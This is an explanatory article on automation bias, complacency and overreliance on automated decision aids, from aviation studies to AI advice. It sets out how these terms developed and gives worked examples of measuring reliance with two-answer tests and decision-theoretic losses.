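# Automation bias, complacency and overreliance on AI decision aids

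## What automation bias, complacency and overreliance are

Automation bias, automation complacency and overreliance are three names for faults in how people work with automated decision aids. An automated decision aid is a system that monitors, warns, recommends or answers while a person makes the final decision. Examples include a cockpit warning light, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a chatbot that drafts a contract for a lawyer to approve. The person is there partly to catch the aid's mistakes, but experiments since the early 1990s have found that people often accept wrong outputs and miss problems that the aid fails to flag.

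### Errors of commission and errors of omission

An error of commission is following an aid's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested this in 1992 with pilots who received a fire warning in a simulator. An automated checklist advised shutting down the wrong engine, and the cockpit instruments showed the mistake. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the healthy engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

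The other case is a real accident, in which a Northwest Airlines jet took off from Detroit on August 16, 1987 without extending its flaps and slats, the movable panels that give a wing enough lift at low speed. The crew had not used the taxi checklist, which covers them, and the take-off warning system that should have alerted the crew was not working. The plane hit a light pole half a mile past the runway, and 154 people died. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, partly blames the crew's complacent reliance on the automation. An error of omission is a failure to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. The Detroit crew made one in the strict sense only if they would have checked the flaps had they never had a warning system, and nobody can now find that out.

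*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on a series of such studies, describes a laboratory experiment in which 80 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid was silent on six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and only one of them followed none.

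The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. But the aid also introduced a kind of error that had hardly existed before, which the total score alone does not show.

### Complacency

Complacency is the oldest of the three terms and comes from the supervision of automatic systems, chiefly in aircraft. In 1976 NASA opened a confidential incident reporting system for pilots and air traffic controllers. Its coding manual, as Prinzel recounts, defined complacency as a self-satisfaction that can make people less watchful because they rely on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) reviewed the first 1,464 incident reports and singled out increasing automation as a source of problems that people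 might not yet fully understand. In one example, radar processing at the Miami control centre failed for five minutes. The signal that should have told controllers their display had frozen also failed, so their screens appeared normal.

The Miami case shows why the definition is awkward. The controllers' assumption that all was well was false, but whether it was unjustified depends on how much checking one could reasonably have expected of them.

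Earl Wiener, a researcher on human factors in aviation, described complacency in 1981 as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". He had noticed how often the word appeared in incident reports and accident analyses, and he called for research that could lead to countermeasures. In one of the first experiments, in 1989, Thackray and Touchstone gave people a simulated air traffic task and an aid that failed twice in two hours. People responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, so there was little sign of complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suspected that the session had been too short and the task too simple. In 1993 they gave participants several tasks at once and found that people were poor at monitoring automation that performed consistently, after only 20 minutes.

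The definitions of 1976 and 1981 describe a state of mind, which an observer cannot see. Experimenters needed something they could count, so the meaning shifted. Automation complacency now means checking an automated system less often than the situation warrants, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. This definition depends heavily on how much checking is warranted, and some researchers dispute that complacency is a scientific concept at all.

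### Bainbridge's ironies

Calling operators self-satisfied blames their character. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought that much of the fault lay in the job. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) dealt mainly with chemical plants, power stations and similar processes, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. The designer considers the operator unreliable and automates whatever can be automated, but leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks amount to watching the system and taking over when it fails, both of which automation makes harder.

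Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again, yet must take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs better than average handling. Taking over also requires understanding what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this understanding, but an operator just summoned by an alarm has no time to do so. Bainbridge also worried that later operators would lack the experience of running plants by hand, which the first people to monitor automated plants relied on.

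She cited vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Monitoring therefore has to rely on an alarm, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She argued that checking the computer's decisions is an impossible task for a human operator. A plant installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. If designers can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them faster and takes more into account than a person can, so nobody can verify them in real time and the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the plant bought the computer because human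 judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why anyone should side with the human when the two disagree.

Bainbridge's conclusion holds where checking means redoing the work, but not as a general rule, because some outputs are far easier to check than to produce. A lawyer, for example, can look up in a minute a citation that would have taken an hour to find. The first thing to find out about any review step is therefore whether it requires redoing the work.

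She proposed remedies, though she trusted none of them completely. She thought automatic systems should fail obviously instead of hiding a fault until it is beyond control. If a person must monitor a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She advised against making the computer fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The last irony she described was that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training that person.

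The human factors profession took up her word "irony". In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) define an irony as a solution that increases a problem, and they apply the term to the field's own standard remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation.

### Automation bias

By the 1990s aircraft had systems that diagnosed faults and told the crew what to do, so crews had to judge advice as well as keep watch. In 1996 Mosier and the social psychologist Linda Skitka gave the name automation bias to the errors that resulted. Their 1998 definition, which Jovchevski and colleagues quote, covers errors of omission and commission that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In plainer terms, automation bias is using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, and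 making errors as a result.

The errors are part of the definition. Someone who approves every recommendation without reading it has the habit from the first day, but it shows only when the aid is wrong, which may take months if the aid is good.

Jovchevski and colleagues identify another condition for automation bias, which is that contrary evidence must have been available. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction displays automation bias if the flight instruments show a discrepancy, but has simply received bad information if nothing contradicts the instruction. They also distinguish a weak form, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the aid anyway. The weak form is hard to tell from complacency, and one influential account explains both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. Distinguishing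 between the weak and strong forms is still useful in practice, because a prompt to look at the gauges might help someone who has not looked but will do little for someone who has looked and trusted the aid instead.

The students in Skitka's experiment followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they underestimated its accuracy. They put it at about 82% on average, when by Skitka's calculation it was 94%. This makes it doubtful that people who follow an aid's wrong instructions simply trust it too much.

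Researchers still disagree about what the concept covers. Jovchevski and colleagues would exclude errors by an operator whose workload was unreasonable. This makes sense for assigning blame, but it matters less for predicting whether errors will get through, because an overworked operator's errors get through too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, broadens the concept to include organisations as well as individuals that favour a system's output over contradictory information.

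### Overreliance and underreliance

People can also rely too little on an aid. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (relying on it when one should not) and its disuse (neglecting it when it would have done better). Research on AI advice makes a similar distinction for individual outputs. Overreliance is accepting an aid's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right.

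NASA's first batch of incident reports describes how underreliance begins. An airline captain landing at San Francisco deliberately steepened his descent after the flaps stuck, and the ground proximity warning to pull up sounded so loudly that the crew could not hear one another. He landed safely. In a letter reprinted by Billings and colleagues, he explained that pilots no longer pulled up at once because the same alarm sounded for several different reasons, and that a few malfunctions were enough to make a pilot seriously doubt it. A pilot who has learned to doubt the alarm may also doubt it when the plane really is approaching a hill. Psychologists have since studied a similar reaction called "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm err tend to avoid it even when it outperforms them.

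Appropriate reliance means recognizing whether advice is right or wrong and acting accordingly. A high rate of agreement with an aid is not evidence of appropriate reliance. If an aid has a reliability of 95%, meaning that its output is correct in 95% of cases, a reviewer who accepts everything will also be right 95% of the time but will catch none of the aid's errors. Reliability figures also depend on how errors are counted. The 94% figure for Skitka's aid counted missed events and wrong instructions separately; taken together, the aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly.

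The three main terms overlap, and many authors use them loosely. Suppose a pharmacist works with a program that screens prescriptions:

| Term | Where it comes from | What defines it | The pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | Supervision of automatic systems | Too little checking | Stops looking at prescriptions that the program passes, and misses a dangerous one |
| Automation bias | Decision support | Errors from using the output in place of one's own search and judgement | Approves the dose that the program suggests, although the patient's chart rules it out |
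| Overreliance | Research on AI advice | Acceptance of wrong output | Thinks a dose is too high, sees that the program accepts it, and gives way |

One event can fit all three rows. The terms differ mostly in what an observer has to record: how often the pharmacist looked, what other information was available, or whether the accepted answer was wrong.

### Aids that warn, recommend or write the answer

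The errors to look for depend on the kind of aid. With an aid that only warns, the main danger is errors of omission, when the aid stays silent and people miss a problem. False alarms cause harm more slowly, as people learn to ignore true ones. An aid that recommends actions also creates a risk of errors of commission. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on a review from 2010, report that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends specific actions instead of supporting the person's analysis.

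An aid that writes a whole answer, such as a language model, can cause both errors in one document. A summary of intelligence reports may state something false and also leave out the one report that mattered. The analyst can't check the summary against a gauge and would have to read the original reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Many users will also read the answer before they have formed a view of their own to compare it with.

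### What someone judging an aid needs to find out

Anyone judging whether users will catch a decision aid's errors needs answers to the questions below. Their order matters most at the start, because measuring how much people defer to the aid is of little use before deciding how much deference is too much.

1. When is following the aid a mistake, given how often the aid and the person are each right?
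2. How can one measure overreliance without mistaking ordinary agreement for it?
3. What have studies of pilots, clinicians and users of language models found, and how large is the effect across them?
4. Why do people miss the errors of an aid?
5. How do reliability, workload, time pressure and accountability change the risk?
6. Who is most susceptible, and do training and experience help?
7. Is human approval a real check, or are reviewers rubber-stamping, that is, approving outputs without an examination that could have changed the decision?
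8. After an accident, how can an investigator tell whether automation bias caused it?
9. What does the law require of the people who oversee the aid?

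## When following an automated aid counts as a mistake

Suppose a program screens a company's invoices and a clerk gives the final approval. The clerk approves a bad invoice without opening it because the program has passed it. The approval was a mistake judged by its outcome, because the invoice was bad. It was also a mistake judged by the clerk's process, because the clerk didn't look, and it would have been one even if the invoice had been correct. A third standard is what a well-informed person would have done, knowing how often the program errs, what a bad invoice costs and how long it takes to check one. That person might also have approved the invoice without opening it.

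### Outcome, process and informed choice

Research on AI advice usually defines overreliance and underreliance by outcome. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that nobody can apply this standard until the outcome is known. Under this standard, a patient who went to the best doctor in the world and had bad luck would have relied on that doctor inappropriately. If an AI gives the same recommendation on two loan applications with the same details, and one borrower repays while the other defaults, then following it was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, although no one could have told the two apart beforehand.

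Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the AI is likely to do better than the person. They imagine someone who has been right 60% of the time and an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, taking the AI's answer is sensible, even if it turns out to be wrong.

People can also rely on an AI perfectly, judged by outcome, and still make many wrong decisions. In another of their examples, Avery alone identifies 80% of images correctly and Blake 50%. Both use an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them see exactly when it is right. They accept its correct answers and otherwise decide for themselves, so Avery ends up at 82% and Blake at 55%, although they rely on the AI equally well.

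*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that users who follow a more accurate system on every decision may get better results, but are merely complying with it rather than relying on it appropriately. The disagreement is partly about whether "appropriate reliance" means a skill or a sensible policy, since someone who always defers doesn't have the skill but may well be following a sensible policy. An employer who pays for a reviewer is presumably paying for the skill, because no reviewer is needed to accept everything.

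A supervisor can judge people by their process before anything goes wrong, by recording whether they opened the file. But this treats all unopened files alike, and people can open a file without reading it.

Some researchers prefer measures other than reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes work that measures only whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that studies of clinical AI should move beyond trust, reliance, acceptance and accuracy on the AI's own task, because these often fail to capture when the AI is useful to clinicians. Most organisations ultimately want the person and the AI to be accurate together, but measuring only their joint accuracy can hide a new kind of error, as it did in Skitka's experiment.

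### When the aid is more accurate than the person

Suppose that in 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a person working alone is right 80% of the time and the aid is right 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the aid is equally likely to err whether the person is right or wrong.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 720 | 80 |
| **Person wrong** | 180 | 20 |

The person and the aid disagree in 260 cases, and the aid is right in 180 of those, or 69%. If the person has no other information, the best policy is to take the aid's answer every time, which gives 900 correct decisions. That policy also gives an overreliance rate of 100%, because the person abandons a correct answer in all 80 cases where only the aid is wrong.

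Now suppose the person tries to be more balanced and sides with the aid in a random 69% of the disagreements. The overreliance rate falls to 69%, but the number of correct decisions also falls, to about 869. Anyone who measured only overreliance would conclude that a training course with this effect had succeeded.

The condition "with nothing else to go on" matters because people usually have some idea which cases they find easy. Suppose the person is right 99% of the time on an easy half of the cases and 61% on a hard half, which still averages 80%, and the aid is right 90% of the time on both. The best policy is then to keep one's own answer on the easy half and take the aid's on the hard half, which gives 945 correct decisions out of 1,000. This policy still has an overreliance rate of 38%, because on the hard half the person gives up about 30 correct answers that they cannot distinguish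 from their wrong ones. An overreliance rate of zero is therefore not a reasonable target.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure reliance as how often a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They define overreliance as doing so more often than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. They divide the person's losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

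In the example with easy and hard cases, the ideal decision-maker sides with the aid in 206 of the 260 disagreements, or 79%. Someone who sides with it 79% of the time, but at random, gets about 879 cases right instead of 945. Because that person follows the aid as often as the ideal decision-maker does, the whole loss is discrimination loss.

The distinction changed how Guo and colleagues interpreted an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but that this hurt their performance only slightly. Accepting its advice on the wrong questions did far more harm, and a general warning to trust the AI less would not fix that. The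 ideal is demanding because the main calculation fits it to the experiment's own results, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from considering the participants' judgments alongside the AI's.

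Some physicians expect medicine to go the same way. According to Medical Economics, an essay published in JAMA in August 2026 argued that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together, and human correction is likely to make its results worse. But in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 study of radiology, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues point out that full automation may not be best if humans have information that the AI lacks. A doctor who has talked to the patient may know something that isn't in the scan. Average accuracy is therefore not enough to decide whether to keep the doctor's opinion, because the value of that opinion depends on the cases in which the doctor knows more.

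### When checking is worth its cost

The example above assumes that the person's own opinion is free. Usually someone has to spend time to get it, and checking pays only when

*chance of error × chance of catching it × loss from the error > cost of checking*

Suppose the clerk's program is wrong about 2% of invoices, and a check costs $6 of the clerk's time and catches 60% of the errors. If an error would lose the company $5,000, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60, but if it would lose only $200, a check is worth $2.40 and the clerk should skip it. Checking breaks even when an error would lose $500.

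The standards then disagree about quite ordinary conduct:

| What the clerk does | By outcome | By process | By informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a wrong $200 invoice unopened | Mistake | Mistake | No mistake |
| Approves a correct $5,000 invoice unopened | No mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| Checks a wrong $5,000 invoice properly but misses the error | Mistake | No mistake | No mistake |

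The answer changes as the program improves. If its error rate falls to 0.1% of invoices, checking a $5,000 invoice is worth $3, and the clerk should stop checking even invoices of that size. The clerk will then miss every error the program makes on them, but by this standard will be right not to check. A hurried check may not be worthwhile either. If the program is wrong 2% of the time and the check catches only 5% of its errors, checking a $5,000 invoice is worth $5, and the company would do better to pay for a proper check or skip checking altogether.

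An average error rate can be misleading here. If the program is wrong about 20% of invoices from new suppliers, checking one of those is worth $24 even when only $200 is at stake. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can err in snow, so experienced photographers override it there.

The formula also leaves out the harm that checking can do. Suppose the clerk wrongly rejects 1% of the correct $5,000 invoices, and each wrong rejection costs as much as a missed error. These rejections lose an average of $49 per invoice (0.98 × 0.01 × $5,000), which cancels most of the $60 gain. If the clerk wrongly rejects 2%, the loss is larger than the gain.

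Whether following an aid is a mistake also depends on whose interests count. If a clerk must clear 200 invoices a day, each check means more overtime for the clerk, while the company bears the loss from an error. Leaving invoices unopened can then be rational for the clerk even if it loses the company money, but that does not justify the arrangement.

A clerk who skips worthwhile checks may not know the risk, or may know it and accept it. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 conference paper is the subject of Aerossurance's *Complacency*, recommended that investigators separate these two possibilities instead of calling both complacency. Telling the clerk the program's error rate might help if the clerk doesn't know the risk, but if the clerk knows and accepts it, the company would have to change what the clerk gains by skipping the check.

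### The case that reliance is often rational

Several researchers have argued that much of what others call complacency or automation bias is sensible behaviour. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that one can show complacency only by comparing how often people monitor with how often they ideally should. Missed failures are not enough, because an ideal monitor would miss some too. For example, if an operator with many instruments should look at a certain gauge every 30 seconds, and a fault shows on it for 10 seconds, an operator who keeps to that schedule will still miss two faults in three. Aerossurance quotes them as saying that to call such behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the design of the system may be at fault.

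Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to calculate the ideal way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several simultaneous tasks, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and applied the model to data from earlier research. People whose automation was consistently reliable monitored inefficiently but improved over time. One would expect complacency to make them worse, so Bagheri and Jamieson doubted that it explained the poor monitoring.

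The ideal depends on which consequences people include when they calculate it, so two people may judge the same operator differently. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas the invoice clerk should check less as the program improves.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, went further and questioned the concept of complacency itself, calling it a folk model, roughly an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. It replaces one label with another, such as overconfidence, instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts. It also cannot be disproved. An investigator can say that a crew missed a failed instrument because they were complacent, then cite the miss as evidence of their complacency.

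Dekker and Hollnagel also objected that people stretch concepts such as complacency to situations they were never meant for. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss on a railway near Doncaster, England, in which track workers walked back along an open line after lunch because they had done so safely earlier. The team agreed that complacency was a factor, although no automation was involved. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus on what people do instead of inferring their state of mind.

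Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu made a similar case for medicine in NEJM AI in 2026, responding to a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which doctors received wrong AI advice. They argued that the harm from wrong AI advice resembles the harm from any wrong information. A wrong laboratory result will also mislead a doctor, and few people would call that a bias towards laboratories. On this view, a trial that compares wrong advice with no advice or correct advice cannot show that people defer to machines in particular. Showing that would require giving some doctors the same wrong advice from a human colleague.

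They proposed that the amount of scrutiny should depend on how accurate the AI is compared with the doctor and on whether the two make the same errors. The overlap can matter as much as the accuracy. In the example of 1,000 cases, the errors were independent, so the person's own answer was right in 80 of the 100 cases where the aid was wrong. That number could range from zero, if the person was also wrong in all of those cases, to 100, if their errors never coincided. At zero, a second opinion from that person would catch none of the aid's errors. To measure the overlap, an organisation has to record what people decide before they see the aid's output, which many never do.

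### Replies to that case

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel by defending the concepts of situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on around one), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, can distinguish them from performance, and can test claims about them. This is a good answer to the charge that such concepts are all unscientific. But complacency, Dekker and Hollnagel's main example, is not one of the three, and even a perfect measure of how much people trust an aid would not establish how much they should trust it.

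Experiments such as Skitka's, in which accurate contrary evidence is in plain view, are stronger evidence against the idea that people miss errors only when checking would not have been worth it. The students who followed the aid's wrong instructions had the correct information in front of them, and checking it was probably not too much work, since students without the aid managed it alongside the same tracking task. Still, a wrong answer in a laboratory matters very little to a student, and outside the laboratory instruments and warnings usually agree. The students may have been following a habit that works well elsewhere.

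Other experiments make the advice nearly always wrong, so that deferring to it cannot be efficient. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, did this with questions about films because following AI advice is usually rational. This design can show that the advice made people's answers worse, but not that they were foolish to expect good advice. The researchers also tested three leading models, which were often right on all but the hardest question, so participants who knew those models had some reason to trust the advice. Participants asked for advice less often when they stood to win or lose money, which suggests that some had been saving effort. But a rational person would do the same, since independent thought is worth more when there is more to lose.

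*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a Flinders University thesis, comes closest to what Moray and Inagaki asked for, though it studies advice rather than monitoring. It compares people with an ideal user of aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's performance more than the worst one did, but people still used them very inefficiently. They came closer to the ideal with less reliable aids, but only because the ideal user ignores a very poor aid. This is good evidence that people do not combine an aid's judgement with their own as well as they could, but weaker evidence of overreliance, because people can also fall short of the ideal by deferring too little.

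## How to measure overreliance

When a clerk approves a bad invoice that an AI aid has passed, the clerk may have deferred to the aid or may have thought the invoice was fine anyway, and the final decision is the same in both cases. To measure overreliance, a tester has to find out what the person would have decided without the aid, usually by asking for an answer both before and after the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) took this procedure from older research on how people use advice from one another, and used it to define measures of reliance that many studies now report.

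### The two-answer test

The test has five steps:

1. Choose cases with known correct answers. The answers must come from people who did not use the aid, because otherwise any errors they missed will count as correct.
2. Show the person a case without the aid's output, and record the answer.
3. Show the aid's output as it would appear at work.
4. Let the person keep or change the answer, and record the final one.
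5. Sort the cases by whether the person's first answer and the aid's output were right.

With yes-or-no answers, four outcomes are informative:

| First answer | Aid | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the aid |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |

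In all of these, the person and the aid disagree at first. When they agree from the start, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the aid. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that the person may have relied on it or simply shared its view. If both are wrong, an error gets through, but the person would have made it without the aid too.

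### A worked example

Suppose a tester gives the clerk 200 old invoices. The program is right about 160 of them and wrong about 40.

| | Clerk first right | Clerk first wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Program right** | 110 | 50 (switches in 35) |
| **Program wrong** | 30 (switches in 12) | 10 |

The clerk keeps the first answer whenever the program agrees with it. The common measures then come out as follows:

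| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the program's ÷ all cases | 167 ÷ 200 = 83.5% |
| Switch rate | Switches to the program's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 47 ÷ 80 = 59% |
| Overreliance rate | Switches to the program's wrong answer ÷ cases where the clerk was first right and the program wrong | 12 ÷ 30 = 40% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept ÷ cases where the clerk was first right and the program wrong | 18 ÷ 30 = 60% |
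| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to the program's right answer ÷ cases where the clerk was first wrong and the program right | 35 ÷ 50 = 70% |

Schemmer and colleagues call RSR and RAIR together the appropriateness of reliance. RSR is simply 100% minus the overreliance rate.

The clerk's accuracy rises from 70% (140 of 200 invoices) to 81.5% (163). Despite this large improvement, the clerk's review adds only three correct decisions to the 160 (80%) the company would get by accepting everything the program says.

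The agreement rate is the easiest of these measures to collect and the least useful. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures on four studies of medical diagnosis, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Radiologists reading knee scans agreed with the AI in 71% of cases, and orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures in 72%. But the radiologists changed their answer to match the AI's in only 3% of cases, and the orthopaedists in 19%. The fracture study had only seven doctors and 12 images, but the contrast still shows that similar agreement rates can come from very different behaviour.

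The switch rate counts good and bad changes of mind alike, so Schemmer and colleagues use two ratios. Someone who never changes an answer has an RSR of 100% and an RAIR of 0%, and someone who always adopts the AI's answer has the reverse.

Their own experiment shows how easy it is to misread one ratio without the other. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw the AI's answer without an explanation had an RSR of 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same participants had a RAIR of only 30%. They switched to the AI's answer in 28% of the cases where it was wrong and 30% of the cases where it was right, so they barely distinguished right advice from wrong. They mostly kept their first answers, which were only 55.5% accurate, so many of the correct answers they kept were probably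 lucky guesses. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI switched in 31% of the cases where it was wrong and 39% of the cases where it was right, which suggests that the explanations helped a little.

The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Measuring only RAIR would have made the explanations with examples look successful.

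A single combined score for appropriate reliance can mislead, because it can rise with no sign that people have become better at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score by two to four points, but people overrode wrong advice in 40% of cases without explanations and 38% with them.

### Numerical answers

Some answers are numbers, such as an estimate of what a repair will cost. Researchers then often use the weight of advice:

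*weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)*

If someone first estimates 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 55, their weight of advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.75. This measures how far the person moved toward the advice, but not whether the move improved the estimate. If the true figure is 58, the person's error shrinks from 18 to 3. If it is 42, the error grows from 2 to 13. Before calling a high weight overreliance, a tester has to know how accurate the person and the aid usually are. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5.

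The formula is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and with yes-or-no answers it can only give 0 or 1. Campagner and colleagues write it with absolute values, so someone who reacts against the advice and drops from 40 to 25 also scores 0.75. Keeping the minus sign avoids this.

### How many cases a test needs

The clerk's overreliance rate of 40% comes from only 30 invoices, because the other 170 gave no opportunity for overreliance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 58%. To measure the rate to within ten percentage points, the tester would need about 92 invoices on which the clerk is initially right and the program is wrong. Getting that many would take about 610 invoices at the rates in the example, or about 12,000 if the program were wrong only 1% of the time.

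Campagner and colleagues criticise RSR and RAIR for using so little of the data and propose an odds ratio that includes every case. For the clerk, it divides the odds of overreliance (12 ÷ 188) by the odds of correct self-reliance (18 ÷ 182), which gives 0.65. But the extra cases contain no information about how the clerk handles wrong advice, so the uncertainty still comes from the same 12 and 18 invoices. Campagner and colleagues interpret values close to or below 1 as no significant sign of automation bias, so the clerk would show none, despite giving up 40% of the correct answers that the program contradicted.

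These sample sizes assume that the cases are independent, which they are not if a few people supply most of them. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a person's score on tests of practical work depends heavily on which tasks they get. A short test may be enough to show that a team misses many errors, but it is a poor basis for ranking the team's members.

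### Following the aid too often, or in the wrong cases

An overreliance rate of 40% suggests that the clerk follows the program too often. Guo and colleagues' distinction between reliance loss (from following the aid too often or too rarely) and discrimination loss (from following it in the wrong cases) leads to a different diagnosis:

| Who decides | Disagreements settled in the program's favour | Correct decisions |
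|---|---|---|
| Someone who accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 160 |
| The clerk | 47 of 80 | 163 |
| Ideal user who follows the program as often as the clerk does | 47 of 80 | 187 |
| Ideal user | 50 of 80 | 190 |

The ideal user always knows who is right, so they fail only on the ten invoices where both the clerk and the program are wrong. The reliance loss is 190 − 187 = 3 decisions, and the discrimination loss is 187 − 163 = 24. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest possible gain over the clerk or the program working alone, whichever does better, which here is 30 decisions. This gives a reliance loss of 10% and a discrimination loss of 80%.

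By this standard the clerk followed the program slightly too rarely, and nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong invoices. As with Bansal and colleagues' law school questions, a general warning to trust the program less would not fix this, but showing the clerk where it tends to fail might.

No real clerk could always know who is right, so a fairer comparison uses only information the clerk had. For example, the tester could group the invoices by supplier and work out whether the clerk or the program was more often right in each group. The result depends on how much the tester thinks the clerk could have known, so it is worth calculating the losses under more than one assumption.

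Guo and colleagues measure lost performance instead of the distance from an ideal reliance rate because a person can be far from that rate without performing any worse. For example, if the person and the aid were both guessing, following the aid 10% of the time would be no worse than following it 90% of the time.

### Whether to ask for a first answer

Asking for a first answer makes people consider the case before they see the advice, which they may not do at work. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and others saw it straight away. There was no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow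 it. A two-answer test may therefore overstate how well people use an aid in workplaces where its output is on the screen from the start.

Repeated use of an aid during a test can also influence the answers people give before seeing its advice. Von Felten and colleagues observed this in a study where 46 people used AI to distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever. In one condition, the AI's training data contained too many dengue cases. If people learn an aid's mistakes in this way, their first answers will be wrong in the same cases as the aid's, and those cases will drop out of the overreliance rate. Testing people before they have used the aid, or including people who never use it, guards against this.

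The alternative is to show the aid's output with the case and record a single answer, as most workplaces do. This requires a randomly assigned control group that answers the same cases without the aid. Suppose that on the 40 invoices the program gets wrong, clerks without it are right 75% of the time and clerks with it 45%. The program has lowered accuracy by 30 points, and 30 ÷ 75 gives the same overreliance rate of 40%, provided its wrong answers never led anyone to a right one. Without the control group, the tester would know that clerks accepted 55% of the wrong outputs, but not how many of those errors they would have made anyway.

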